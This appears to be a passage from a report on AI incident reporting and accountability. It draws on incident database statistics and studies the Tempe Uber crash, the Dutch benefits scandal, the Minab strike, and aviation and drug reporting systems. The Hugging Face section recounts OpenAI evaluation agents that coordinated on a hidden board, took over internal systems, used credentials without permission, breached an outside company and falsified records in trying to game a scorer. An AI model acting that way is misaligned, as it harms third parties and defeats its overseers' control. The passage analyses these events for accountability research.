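Going by the percentages, about 15% of incidents with an unknown developer and deployer had a tagged response, compared with about 4% of those in which one known organisation was both. An unknown company cannot issue a statement, so the tagged reports in the first group had to come from other people. The comparison therefore mostly reflects public reaction. We can learn little from it about whether those responsible answered for the harm, and it does not show that identifying them makes a response less likely.

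Chance could also explain part of this pattern. Incidents with the same developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the 48 incidents with responses. That is 16 incidents, when about 22 would be expected. A random draw of 48 incidents would include 16 or fewer such incidents about one time in 15. But 14 of the incidents with responses had no known actor, when four or five would be expected, and chance is not a plausible explanation for an excess that large.

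The kind of harm is a better explanation. Four-fifths of the incidents with no known actor involved deepfakes, and nobody needs technical knowledge to see why a fake nude image of a schoolgirl is wrong. A misread payslip is less striking and takes longer to explain. Deepfakes also tend to have sympathetic or famous victims. Tom Hanks could count on press coverage when he objected to a fake advertisement that used his likeness. If the identifiability effect applies to victims, a named child could move people even when the perpetrator is unknown.

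News coverage probably also affects which incidents have a recorded response. The 48 incidents with responses had an average of 13 reports each, while the others had between four and five. More reports give an editor more chances to find a response to tag. It is hard to tell whether the coverage or the response came first, because parents who hold meetings and lobby Congress also give journalists more to write about.

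The editors' tagging practices could have widened the difference. They first tagged statements from companies and gradually included reactions from anyone. They also started tagging in 2023, when generative AI was making deepfakes much easier to produce, so they may have been more likely to tag deepfake cases than older kinds of incident. Most contributors submit only one report, while a few submit hundreds. One of those few told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

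A fairer test would compare deepfake cases at schools where the perpetrator was identified with similar cases where nobody was. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence that people can act on an incident without an identified culprit, but weak evidence that the lack of one prompts them to act. Richards and colleagues warn that the database is not a representative sample of AI harms.

They also criticise the public reaction to deepfakes for concentrating on whoever made the images. Social media companies help to hide the perpetrators by letting people post anonymously and without declaring the source, but these companies received little attention in the debate or the proposed laws. In a long supply chain, some actors can make others harder to identify.

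### One incident or many

All these percentages depend on what counts as one incident. If an editor recorded each of the 20 stopped payments as a separate incident and the vendor apologised to one household, the response rate would be 5%. If the editor recorded the faulty rule as a single incident, the same apology would make the rate 100%. The 41 Tesla crashes among the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied raise the same problem, because one company statement could concern all of them but be tagged under only one.

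Paeth and colleagues, who edit or have worked with the database, give several reasons why incidents are hard to count. Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm stopped, because some children went into foster care. The editors recorded the whole scandal as one incident, though they could have counted each family separately.

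Other failures recur, as when a translation program makes the same offensive mistake for thousands of people. The editors proposed classing such repeats as *variants*, meaning incidents that share their causes and AI system with a known incident and produce similar harm. The benefits case would fit this category well, with one town's error as the incident and the other 19 as variants. But an editor could group them only after someone had done part of the attribution, by finding that all the towns used the same tool and that back-payments had caused every error.

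The OECD's software groups events by the similarity of their summaries. It adds new articles to an entry for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event by mistake. Twenty local stories spread over a year could therefore become twenty entries, and a long scandal could appear as several short ones.

Grouping can also change whom people blame. After a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a parked police car in California, journalists noted that it was the third reported Autopilot crash into an emergency vehicle. They asked why Tesla could sell an unfinished system, and did not blame the driver. This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, and it probably happened because the crashes were easy to recognise as the same failure.

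Aggregate harms are harder still, because there may be no individual case to start from. One incident in the database concerns a finding that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues include such incidents but acknowledge that it is unclear whether any particular viewer was harmed. They add that some facts can never be known, for instance when an operator did not keep the logs or somebody destroyed them. One of the database's classification schemes therefore marks each suspected technical cause as "known" or "potential".

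### What never becomes a record

The records are almost exclusively in English, according to Richards and colleagues, though editors have tried to look further. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that election deepfakes in Kosovo prompted a search through older local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 incidents the database added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, and many had received little or no attention abroad. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A similar search in another small country might well turn up as many.

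Only eight of those 148 incidents were in the category for surveillance, civil rights and automated decisions by institutions, compared with 27 for scams and impersonation. Automated mistakes by public bodies may be underreported. A household whose payment stops may never learn that software was involved, and one late payment doesn't make the news. Scams are easier to record because victims know that something has happened, and banks and the police publish warnings.

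An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts stories from the monitor into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of the coverage has grown while others' has shrunk. A theme can drop out of the news because the harm has stopped or because journalists have lost interest, and article counts don't show which.

#### People and automated monitors

Companies keep their own records of failures, which don't depend on the press. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed Microsoft's internal incident reports from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, the figure Sidhu and colleagues give, but only 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

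The newness of the services explains part of the difference. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. A monitor can easily measure how many requests fail in an hour, but it has much more difficulty detecting that a fluent answer is wrong. Users often reported such answers. The monitors also gave more false alarms than people did (11.0% against 6.6%).

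However, most of these incidents had little to do with social harm. Among the serious ones that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 85.5% were failed deployments or slow and unavailable services, and 14.5% involved bad output or faulty content filters. The 38.3% therefore does not measure how often people notice discrimination or a wrongly stopped benefit. But if monitors miss this much in a company that watches its own servers, they are unlikely to detect harm outside it, such as a rent payment missed because a benefit was stopped.

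The Microsoft records also show that engineers can repair a system before they can fully explain the failure. Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. They often reversed a recent update or improvised a remedy first, because a proper fix took longer. One symptom could have several causes, and gibberish from a model, for example, might come from a worn-out chip. About 14% of reports from people had to move from one team to another, compared with about 9% of those from automated monitors.

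### Why companies keep their records private

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would build their own databases and share them. Eight years later, this has not happened on the scale he wanted, mainly, he says, because of liability. A victim must show harm to sue for damages, so a company that documents harm caused by its AI may be creating evidence against itself. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Lawyers in such cases can demand internal documents, which gives the companies that know most about a failure the strongest reason not to record it.

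Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which contain similar information without the word "harm". McGregor advises them to record incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing liability. McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents. Governments already have systems for sharing information about security flaws, and powerful companies are less likely to oppose reporting of security incidents than a public list of harms.

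The advice is realistic about what companies will agree to, but it would help little in the benefits case. A misread payslip is not a security incident, so a government that followed the advice would not collect the towns' reports at first. Even if the vendor corrected its rule after an internal review, the 20 households might never find out why their money had stopped.

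## Four cases in which responsibility was spread or disputed

News stories rarely include the logs, memos and test plans that explain a failure, but investigators can sometimes obtain them. They have published detailed findings on a death caused by a self-driving test car, a Dutch benefits scandal, and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Official findings on the fourth case, a military strike on a school in Iran, are not yet public.

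### The test-car death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Automated driving software was in control, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if it failed. Police respond to deaths on public roads, so nobody had to uncover this incident.

The safety driver drew attention first. Tempe police released dashcam footage showing her looking away from the road for several seconds and looking up just before the impact. In May, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published preliminary findings (Connecticut Public, 2018). The driver had told investigators that she was watching the car's display and had not used either of her phones before the crash. The NTSB also noted that the driving system had operated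 normally, with no faults or diagnostic messages.

It was true but misleading to say that the system had no fault, because the problem was how Uber had designed it. According to Bus & Motorcoach News, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At about 40 miles an hour, a car travels roughly 100 metres in that time. WLRN's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) adds that Uber had not designed the braking system to avoid an imminent collision. A law that required reports only of malfunctions would arguably not have covered this crash.

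The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), took 20 months. It gives the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, which contradicts her first account. But the investigators also found that Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the boredom of watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months before the crash, and its managers rarely checked the video of drivers at work. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's inadequate supervision of automated vehicle testing as contributing factors.

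The criminal case was much narrower, and only the safety driver faced prosecution. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Both the NTSB and the prosecutors put the driver first, but they differed in what they could do about the other causes. The investigators could send recommendations to Uber, Arizona and the federal road-safety regulator. A prosecutor needs a defendant who has committed a crime, and it is hard to bring criminal charges over a weak safety culture. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone fits the result of the prosecution better than it fits the driver, who had a single task and, according to the NTSB's findings, was not doing it.

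In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) re-examined the public investigation documents and identified 24 sources of risk, grouped as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The crash offers plausible examples of each. Arizona's light supervision was structural, the decision to leave one person in the car was organisational, and the software's trouble with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk was technological. Epistemic risks concern what people know or can find out, such as managers not knowing how drivers behaved because they seldom looked at the video. The inadequate safety culture that the NTSB described is a cultural risk.

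The exact number, 24, matters little because another analyst could split or merge the same facts and get 15 or 40. The list also doesn't establish how much each source mattered. It is useful because it gives regulators and companies more things to change than one driver's attention. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) later applied the same five headings to AI in healthcare, which suggests that they are not specific to cars.

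Some facts about the case never became public. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil court examined the company's decisions in public. The driver pleaded guilty, so there was no criminal trial either. Without the NTSB's investigation, the public record would consist largely of a police video and a plea agreement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

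In Tempe, investigators traced one visible death to many causes, while many families in the Netherlands suffered for years before anyone in power accepted that their cases were connected.

Dutch parents who pay for childcare can claim a benefit towards the cost, and the tax authority pays it in advance. Between about 2005 and 2019, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, or punished small mistakes as severely as fraud. Parents had to pay back whole years of benefit. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

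Several decisions together caused this. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove they had paid a few hundred euros of their own contribution might owe more than €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld that reading until October 2019. An anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agencies they used. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and a foreign nationality could raise the score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how civil servants reviewed the highest-scoring applications without being able to see the reasons for the scores.

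The case resembles the invented example of the 20 towns, except that one authority held all the files. Each family received its own letters, brought its own appeal, and could reasonably think it had mislaid a receipt. The courts also dealt with one family at a time, and the authority did not always give the courts the complete file. A judge who followed the established reading of the law would have seen a parent with missing paperwork and ruled against the parent.

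A chance personal connection first linked the cases. In 2014 the authority stopped the payments of parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The agency's owner was married to a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, who took on many of the parents' cases and saw that their letters were alike. The National Ombudsman investigated and in August 2017 published a report on 232 of these families, criticising the authority's approach as disproportionately harsh and recommending compensation.

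Even this did not end it. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published leaked documents. In March 2017 the authority's legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, had correctly concluded in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly towards the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. The authority carried on for more than two years, and the memo did not reach parliament until October 2020. An internal report may have no effect if no outsider receives it.

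In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and later imposed a fine of €2.75 million. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament for passing such a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh reading of it.

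Criticising this widely is probably accurate, and it shows why Thompson disliked spreading responsibility over everyone. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an election that was due anyway, and the same prime minister led the next cabinet. The public prosecutor decided that month not to open a criminal investigation, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity for acts of this kind and partly because there was no sign that individual officials had meant to commit the offences. This is close to a legal responsibility void, because the organisation that did the harm could not be prosecuted and its members lacked the intent that a crime required.

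How much the software contributed is still uncertain. The anti-fraud team, not the risk model, singled out the Eindhoven parents, so an inquiry limited to the model would have missed the families whose complaints exposed the scandal. For other families, it may be impossible to determine whether the model, an official's suspicion or a missing receipt triggered the check. Parents who asked for their files in 2019 received blacked-out pages.

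### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to see how well its models could hack. Each AI agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. KQED noted that the company had told the models to hack, but not to break into somebody else's servers.

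OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

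The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. Many agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the strings. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

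Accounts of the motive differ slightly. Hugging Face concluded that the intruder wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI also says that looking up solutions was a main motive. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. As the victim, Hugging Face could see which files the intruder went for, but the reasons could be found only in OpenAI's records.

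#### Two halves of one incident

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. OpenAI gives most of these dates in its technical report:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the evaluation and the board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
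| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down a shared software service, and staff find that agents have taken control of it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and the two companies compare evidence |
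| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

On 17 July OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, wrote to Hugging Face as a possible fellow victim. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server. Neither company had enough evidence to give a full account of the attack alone.

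Hugging Face had stopped the attack and told the public about it before OpenAI identified itself as the source. Its report was useful even though it didn't name a culprit. OpenAI would probably have got in touch anyway once it found the credentials, but by then both companies knew of an intrusion to match them to. California's account of how OpenAI found out is less favorable to the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* interprets OpenAI as claiming that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. By OpenAI's own account, a security alert on 19 July came first.

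#### An investigation by invitation

Without the METR investigation, the public would have only OpenAI's description of how its own agents organised themselves. But unlike in an NTSB inquiry, the company under investigation helped set the scope. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The seven questions the parties agreed on did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

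OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They also admit they worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders in if they were too harsh, and that this affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but this pressure is a strong argument for having investigators who don't need a company's invitation.

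The evidence was also hard to verify. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies from these agents, but were not confident that they would have caught them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the attacking agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, and Wijk and colleagues concede that they might have missed better ones.

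OpenAI also leaves one affected company unnamed, calling it only "Organization 1". OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data refers to its own customers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) notes that the agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face.

#### Agents, team or company

Public officials pursued OpenAI directly. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but by OpenAI's account the main one never left the company's research systems. California sent a subpoena at the end of September and sued on 16 November.

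The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100", a placeholder that lets a Californian lawsuit begin before the plaintiff has identified everyone responsible. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and wants court orders, penalties and the surrender of profits. Neither claim requires proof that somebody at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. A case under hacking law might, because the offence depends on *knowingly* hacking, as the security researcher Marcus Hutchins put it in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state has singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

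There is a case for treating the agents as the wrongdoers. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and then joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The collective would also do better than the benefits supply chain on Jørgensen and colleagues' behavioural test, because the shared aim of fooling the scorer predicts much of what its members did. However, the agents did not always act as a unit. OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that another was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

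But about 95% of the 700 agents involved were copies of a single research model, so an investigator deciding what to fix would be dealing mostly with one model, not 700 separate actors. The agents can't pay Hugging Face or answer a subpoena. OpenAI has shut the model down and locked away its weights, the numbers that define it, which prevents that model from doing the same thing again. The shutdown doesn't compensate anyone or explain why OpenAI trained a model to be so persistent and then ran it with so little supervision.

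The evaluation team and the on-call staff are the next candidates for responsibility. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using a shared service as a message board and as a route through the network, and advised that the run could continue. It looks like a human could have stopped the run then, but the people who had seen the board in late May were on another team, and, according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the board meant. If OpenAI named the person on call that day, that person would be an almost perfect moral crumple zone. Whoever approved the restart on 7 July has more to explain, because by then agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI has not said publicly who that was or what they had read.

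The company is the best unit for reporting, repair and compensation. Only the company had all the warnings, even if no single employee did, and only it could have changed the testing environment, the training and the rules for stopping a run. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", taking one side in the dispute about how precisely anyone must foresee a harm. After 27 June, it was certainly foreseeable that agents would misuse shared systems. An attack on Hugging Face in particular was harder to predict, but OpenAI's investigators later found a warning in the logs that apparently nobody had read. Agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May.

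Naming the company should not end the inquiry into the people inside it, for the reason Thompson gave about the 11 September commission. If the case goes to trial, California may learn who had the power to refuse the restart and what they knew. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet tested the state's allegations. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so.

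### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *Newsweek*, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reports that Maven, a targeting system that the software company Palantir supplies to the American military, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

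Nobody disputes that this happened. The dispute is over why, and the people who have spoken about it give these accounts:

- American officials, speaking to the press, have blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that others ignored, and too much reliance on AI.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as *Outlook India* reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).
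- Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to *The Next Web*.
- The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the war began.

These statements conflict less than they appear to. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an old record still listed the site as military, that software therefore proposed it as a target, and that an officer approved it without checking a recent image. Palantir could then truthfully say that its software had worked as designed, just as Uber's car had no faults to report. Amodei could truthfully say that a human had decided, and an official could truthfully blame old intelligence. The record, the software and the officer's approval would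 all be causes on Porter and colleagues' test.

AI may also have had no part in choosing this target. A large campaign can use an AI system for most of its targets and select others by hand, and the public evidence doesn't show how this one was chosen. The pace of the strikes is only suggestive. A thousand targets in a day averages one about every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked in parallel over a longer period, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

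Much of the answer could come from records of when somebody last updated the site's entry, whether the software showed the reviewer that date, who received the warnings, and how much time the reviewer had. The military presumably has most of these records. An AI supplier may have only some, which would explain how the head of a company could be unsure whether its model had contributed to the deaths of 120 children. If that is the reason, suppliers to armed forces cannot reliably report such incidents, however willing they are, unless the customer tells them what happened.

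The phrase "a human makes the final decision" needs particular care because it points to a person who may be to blame but describes only a procedure. An approval can involve anything from an hour's study to a single click. UnitedHealth defended its algorithm in much the same way. The public may accept such a defence too readily if Nyilasy and colleagues' results on bank loans also apply to warfare, which is a very different setting. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, there is no good basis for blaming the failure mainly on the software, the intelligence or the person who approved the strike.

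### The four cases compared

The cases differ most in who could compel an answer:

| | Tempe | Dutch benefits | Hugging Face | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the pattern or event surfaced | A death on a public road | A lawyer saw many similar letters | The victim detected an intrusion | A strike that killed about 120 children |
| Who faced consequences | The safety driver | The cabinet and the tax authority | OpenAI, in a pending lawsuit | Nobody, on the public record |
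| Main investigator | A federal safety agency | The ombudsman, a regulator and parliament | OpenAI, with outsiders it invited | The Pentagon |
| Main gap in the public record | What a trial would have revealed | Why a given family came under suspicion | Who decided to let the tests continue | What part AI played |

How quickly a failure became public did not depend on identifying who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion within days, while the attacker was still unidentified. The Dutch tax authority knew that it had stopped the parents' payments itself, but the scandal still took years to come out. The families lacked someone who would read their cases together and had the power to demand the files. The ombudsman had some of that power and parliament had more, but neither used it until an outsider had noticed the pattern.

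Outside investigators also changed what was being examined. In Tempe, they shifted the focus from a driver's phone to a company's safety practices and a state's supervision, and in the Netherlands, from parents' paperwork to the conduct of every branch of the state. The METR team was outside OpenAI but worked within OpenAI's terms, and it produced an excellent account of the agents and almost nothing about the managers. This fits the idea that investigators find causes wherever they are allowed to look. Four cases can't prove it, and the harms were so different that other explanations are easy to think of.

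The consequences did not closely match how much each party had contributed. The only person convicted of a crime was the one closest to the harm. The Dutch cabinet resigned together, so nobody had to say whose decision had been the worst. OpenAI may yet face greater consequences than either, and its employees have remained anonymous.

All four cases are here because they became famous, which limits what readers can conclude from them. Each had a feature that drew attention: a death on the road, a persistent lawyer, a victim with its own security team, a bombed school. Readers can't tell from known cases how many other failures lacked such a feature, or whether investigators would have found the same causes in them.

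One company's figures give a rough indication of the gap. Xinhua reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27 of them. If the state is right, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed about two-thirds of the incidents it had identified. Neither figure includes incidents it never noticed.

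## Reporting in aviation, medicine and road transport

Airlines, drug companies and carmakers also have reasons not to disclose failures, and regulators have spent decades finding ways to learn about them. American aviation protects people who report their own mistakes. Medicines regulators accept reports from anyone who suspects a side effect. Since 2021, the American road-safety regulator has required companies to report serious crashes if an automated driving system was on shortly before the crash, whoever was to blame.

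Wei and Heim's study of nine American industries compares systems like these with AI in mind. Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven choices: its goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. The three systems differ on most of them:

| | Aviation hazards | Side effects of medicines | Automated-vehicle crashes |
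|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Learning | Learning | Finding defects |
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, anyone else | Patients, doctors, manufacturers | 106 named companies |
| Who receives the report | NASA | The medicines regulator | The road-safety regulator |
| Mildest event covered | A hazard that has hurt nobody | A suspected reaction | A crash |
| Compulsory? | No | For manufacturers | Yes |
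| Reporter's identity | NASA removes it | Confidential for patients and doctors | The company's name is public |
| What may follow | Safety warnings | New warnings, withdrawal | Investigation, recall |

Wei and Heim picked their cases by hand, all from one country, and did not weigh costs against benefits. Their comparison is therefore more useful for suggesting designs than for showing which ones work.

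### Confidential reports to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can punish them, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to an agency with no power over pilots, so it gave NASA the job of receiving the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the programme's rules.

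Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, climbs to 11,000 feet instead of 10,000, and reports the mistake to NASA. The report form has an identification strip with the pilot's name, which NASA's staff can use to contact the pilot with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, return it and keep no copy. They also delete anything in the report that could identify the pilot or anyone else it names. The FAA promises not to ask for the report, and its regulations bar it from using such reports to punish people. If the hazard is urgent, NASA passes on a warning without the names.

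The FAA may still learn about the climb from radar records and find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot has had no violation on record for five years and can use the stamped strip to prove that they reported the mistake to NASA in time. The deadline is 10 days after the mistake, or after the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The protection does not cover:

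- deliberate violations;
- crimes;
- accidents;
- cases that show a lack of qualification or competence.

NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the reporter's name. In American aviation, an "accident" involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Confidentiality therefore covers near misses and minor incidents, but not accidents.

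A report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System protects only the person who files it. *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Gilbert, 2007) describes pilots who tried to file on behalf of their first officers as well, which left the first officers without protection. NASA also wanted separate reports because several accounts of one event give a fuller picture. In the benefits case, the caseworker saw a warning flag and the vendor's engineers could have seen a misread payslip, so neither could have described the whole failure.

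### Investigating accidents without deciding liability

An annex to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes prevention the sole purpose of safety investigations into aircraft crashes and leaves decisions about blame or liability to others. The US National Transportation Safety Board follows this principle when it investigates road accidents as well as air accidents. It invites manufacturers and operators to lend it specialists, but excludes anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Under American law, lawyers cannot use the board's conclusions about probable cause in lawsuits for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators collect. According to Wei and Heim, one reason companies take part is that it gives them access to information about the accident.

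An investigation of this kind can still single out one person, as happened to the safety driver in Tempe. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes two more NTSB reports, published in March 2026, on fatal crashes involving driver-assistance systems. The board attributed both crashes to drivers who had relied too heavily on the automation. It also recommended federal safety regulations for such systems, but the road-safety regulator had not responded by June. The NTSB cannot punish anyone, which probably helps it get cooperation, but it also has no power to enforce its recommendations.

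### Reporting a suspicion about a medicine

The NTSB spent 20 months investigating one death in Tempe. Medicines regulators receive far too many reports to spend that long on each, and many reports describe events that would have happened without the medicine. For example, a patient who gets a headache after taking a new pill might have had one anyway.

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected reactions and look for patterns later. Britain's Yellow Card scheme has done this since 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Under international guidelines, a valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. American manufacturers must pass on reports of serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, and under the regulations a report is not an admission that the drug was responsible.

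A benefits office could meet the same standard on the day a household complained, without having to know whether the main problem was the payslip model, the vendor's flag or its own settings. It would need to identify the household, the caseworker and the tool, and state that a payment had wrongly stopped.

#### The proportional reporting ratio

The *proportional reporting ratio* is a simple way to find patterns in such reports. It compares how large a share of one product's reports concern a particular problem with the same share for all other products. Suppose a national authority has collected 10,000 reports about AI tools of every kind:

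| | Wrongly stopped payments | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits tool | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other tools | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |

The ratio is (20/200)/(100/9,800) = 9.8. Stopped payments make up 10% of the reports about the benefits tool and about 1% of all other reports. If the tool were typical, its 200 reports would include about two stopped payments instead of 20.

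Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis described the method in 2001. They suggested that analysts investigate a ratio of at least 2 if it is based on at least three reports and has a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance. The chi-squared value for the benefits tool is about 130.

No single town could have seen this. Suppose each of the 20 towns sent in ten reports about the tool, one of which concerned a stopped payment. For an ordinary tool, there is about a one in ten chance that ten reports would include at least one stopped payment, so one such report is no cause for alarm. A town also cannot know what share is normal for other tools.

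The calculation needs the product's name but no information about fault. Missing names affect the result surprisingly little. If half the towns wrote only "benefits software", and the authority counted their 100 reports with those about other tools, the ratio would be (10/100)/(110/9,900) = 9.0. Inconsistent names are a bigger problem. If the vendor sold the tool under ten brand names, each might have only two reports of stopped payments, below the minimum of three.

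#### Why 9.8 proves neither cause nor frequency

A high ratio may reflect only what the tool is for, since a benefits tool can stop somebody's payments and a translation program cannot. Suppose 90 of the 100 stopped payments in the second row were among 900 reports about rival benefits tools. Compared with those rivals alone, the tool's ratio would be (20/200)/(90/900) = 1.0, so it would look no worse than they do.

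Drug analysts have the same difficulty, since people who take cancer drugs often die of cancer. Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. About 70% were already known reactions, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further study.

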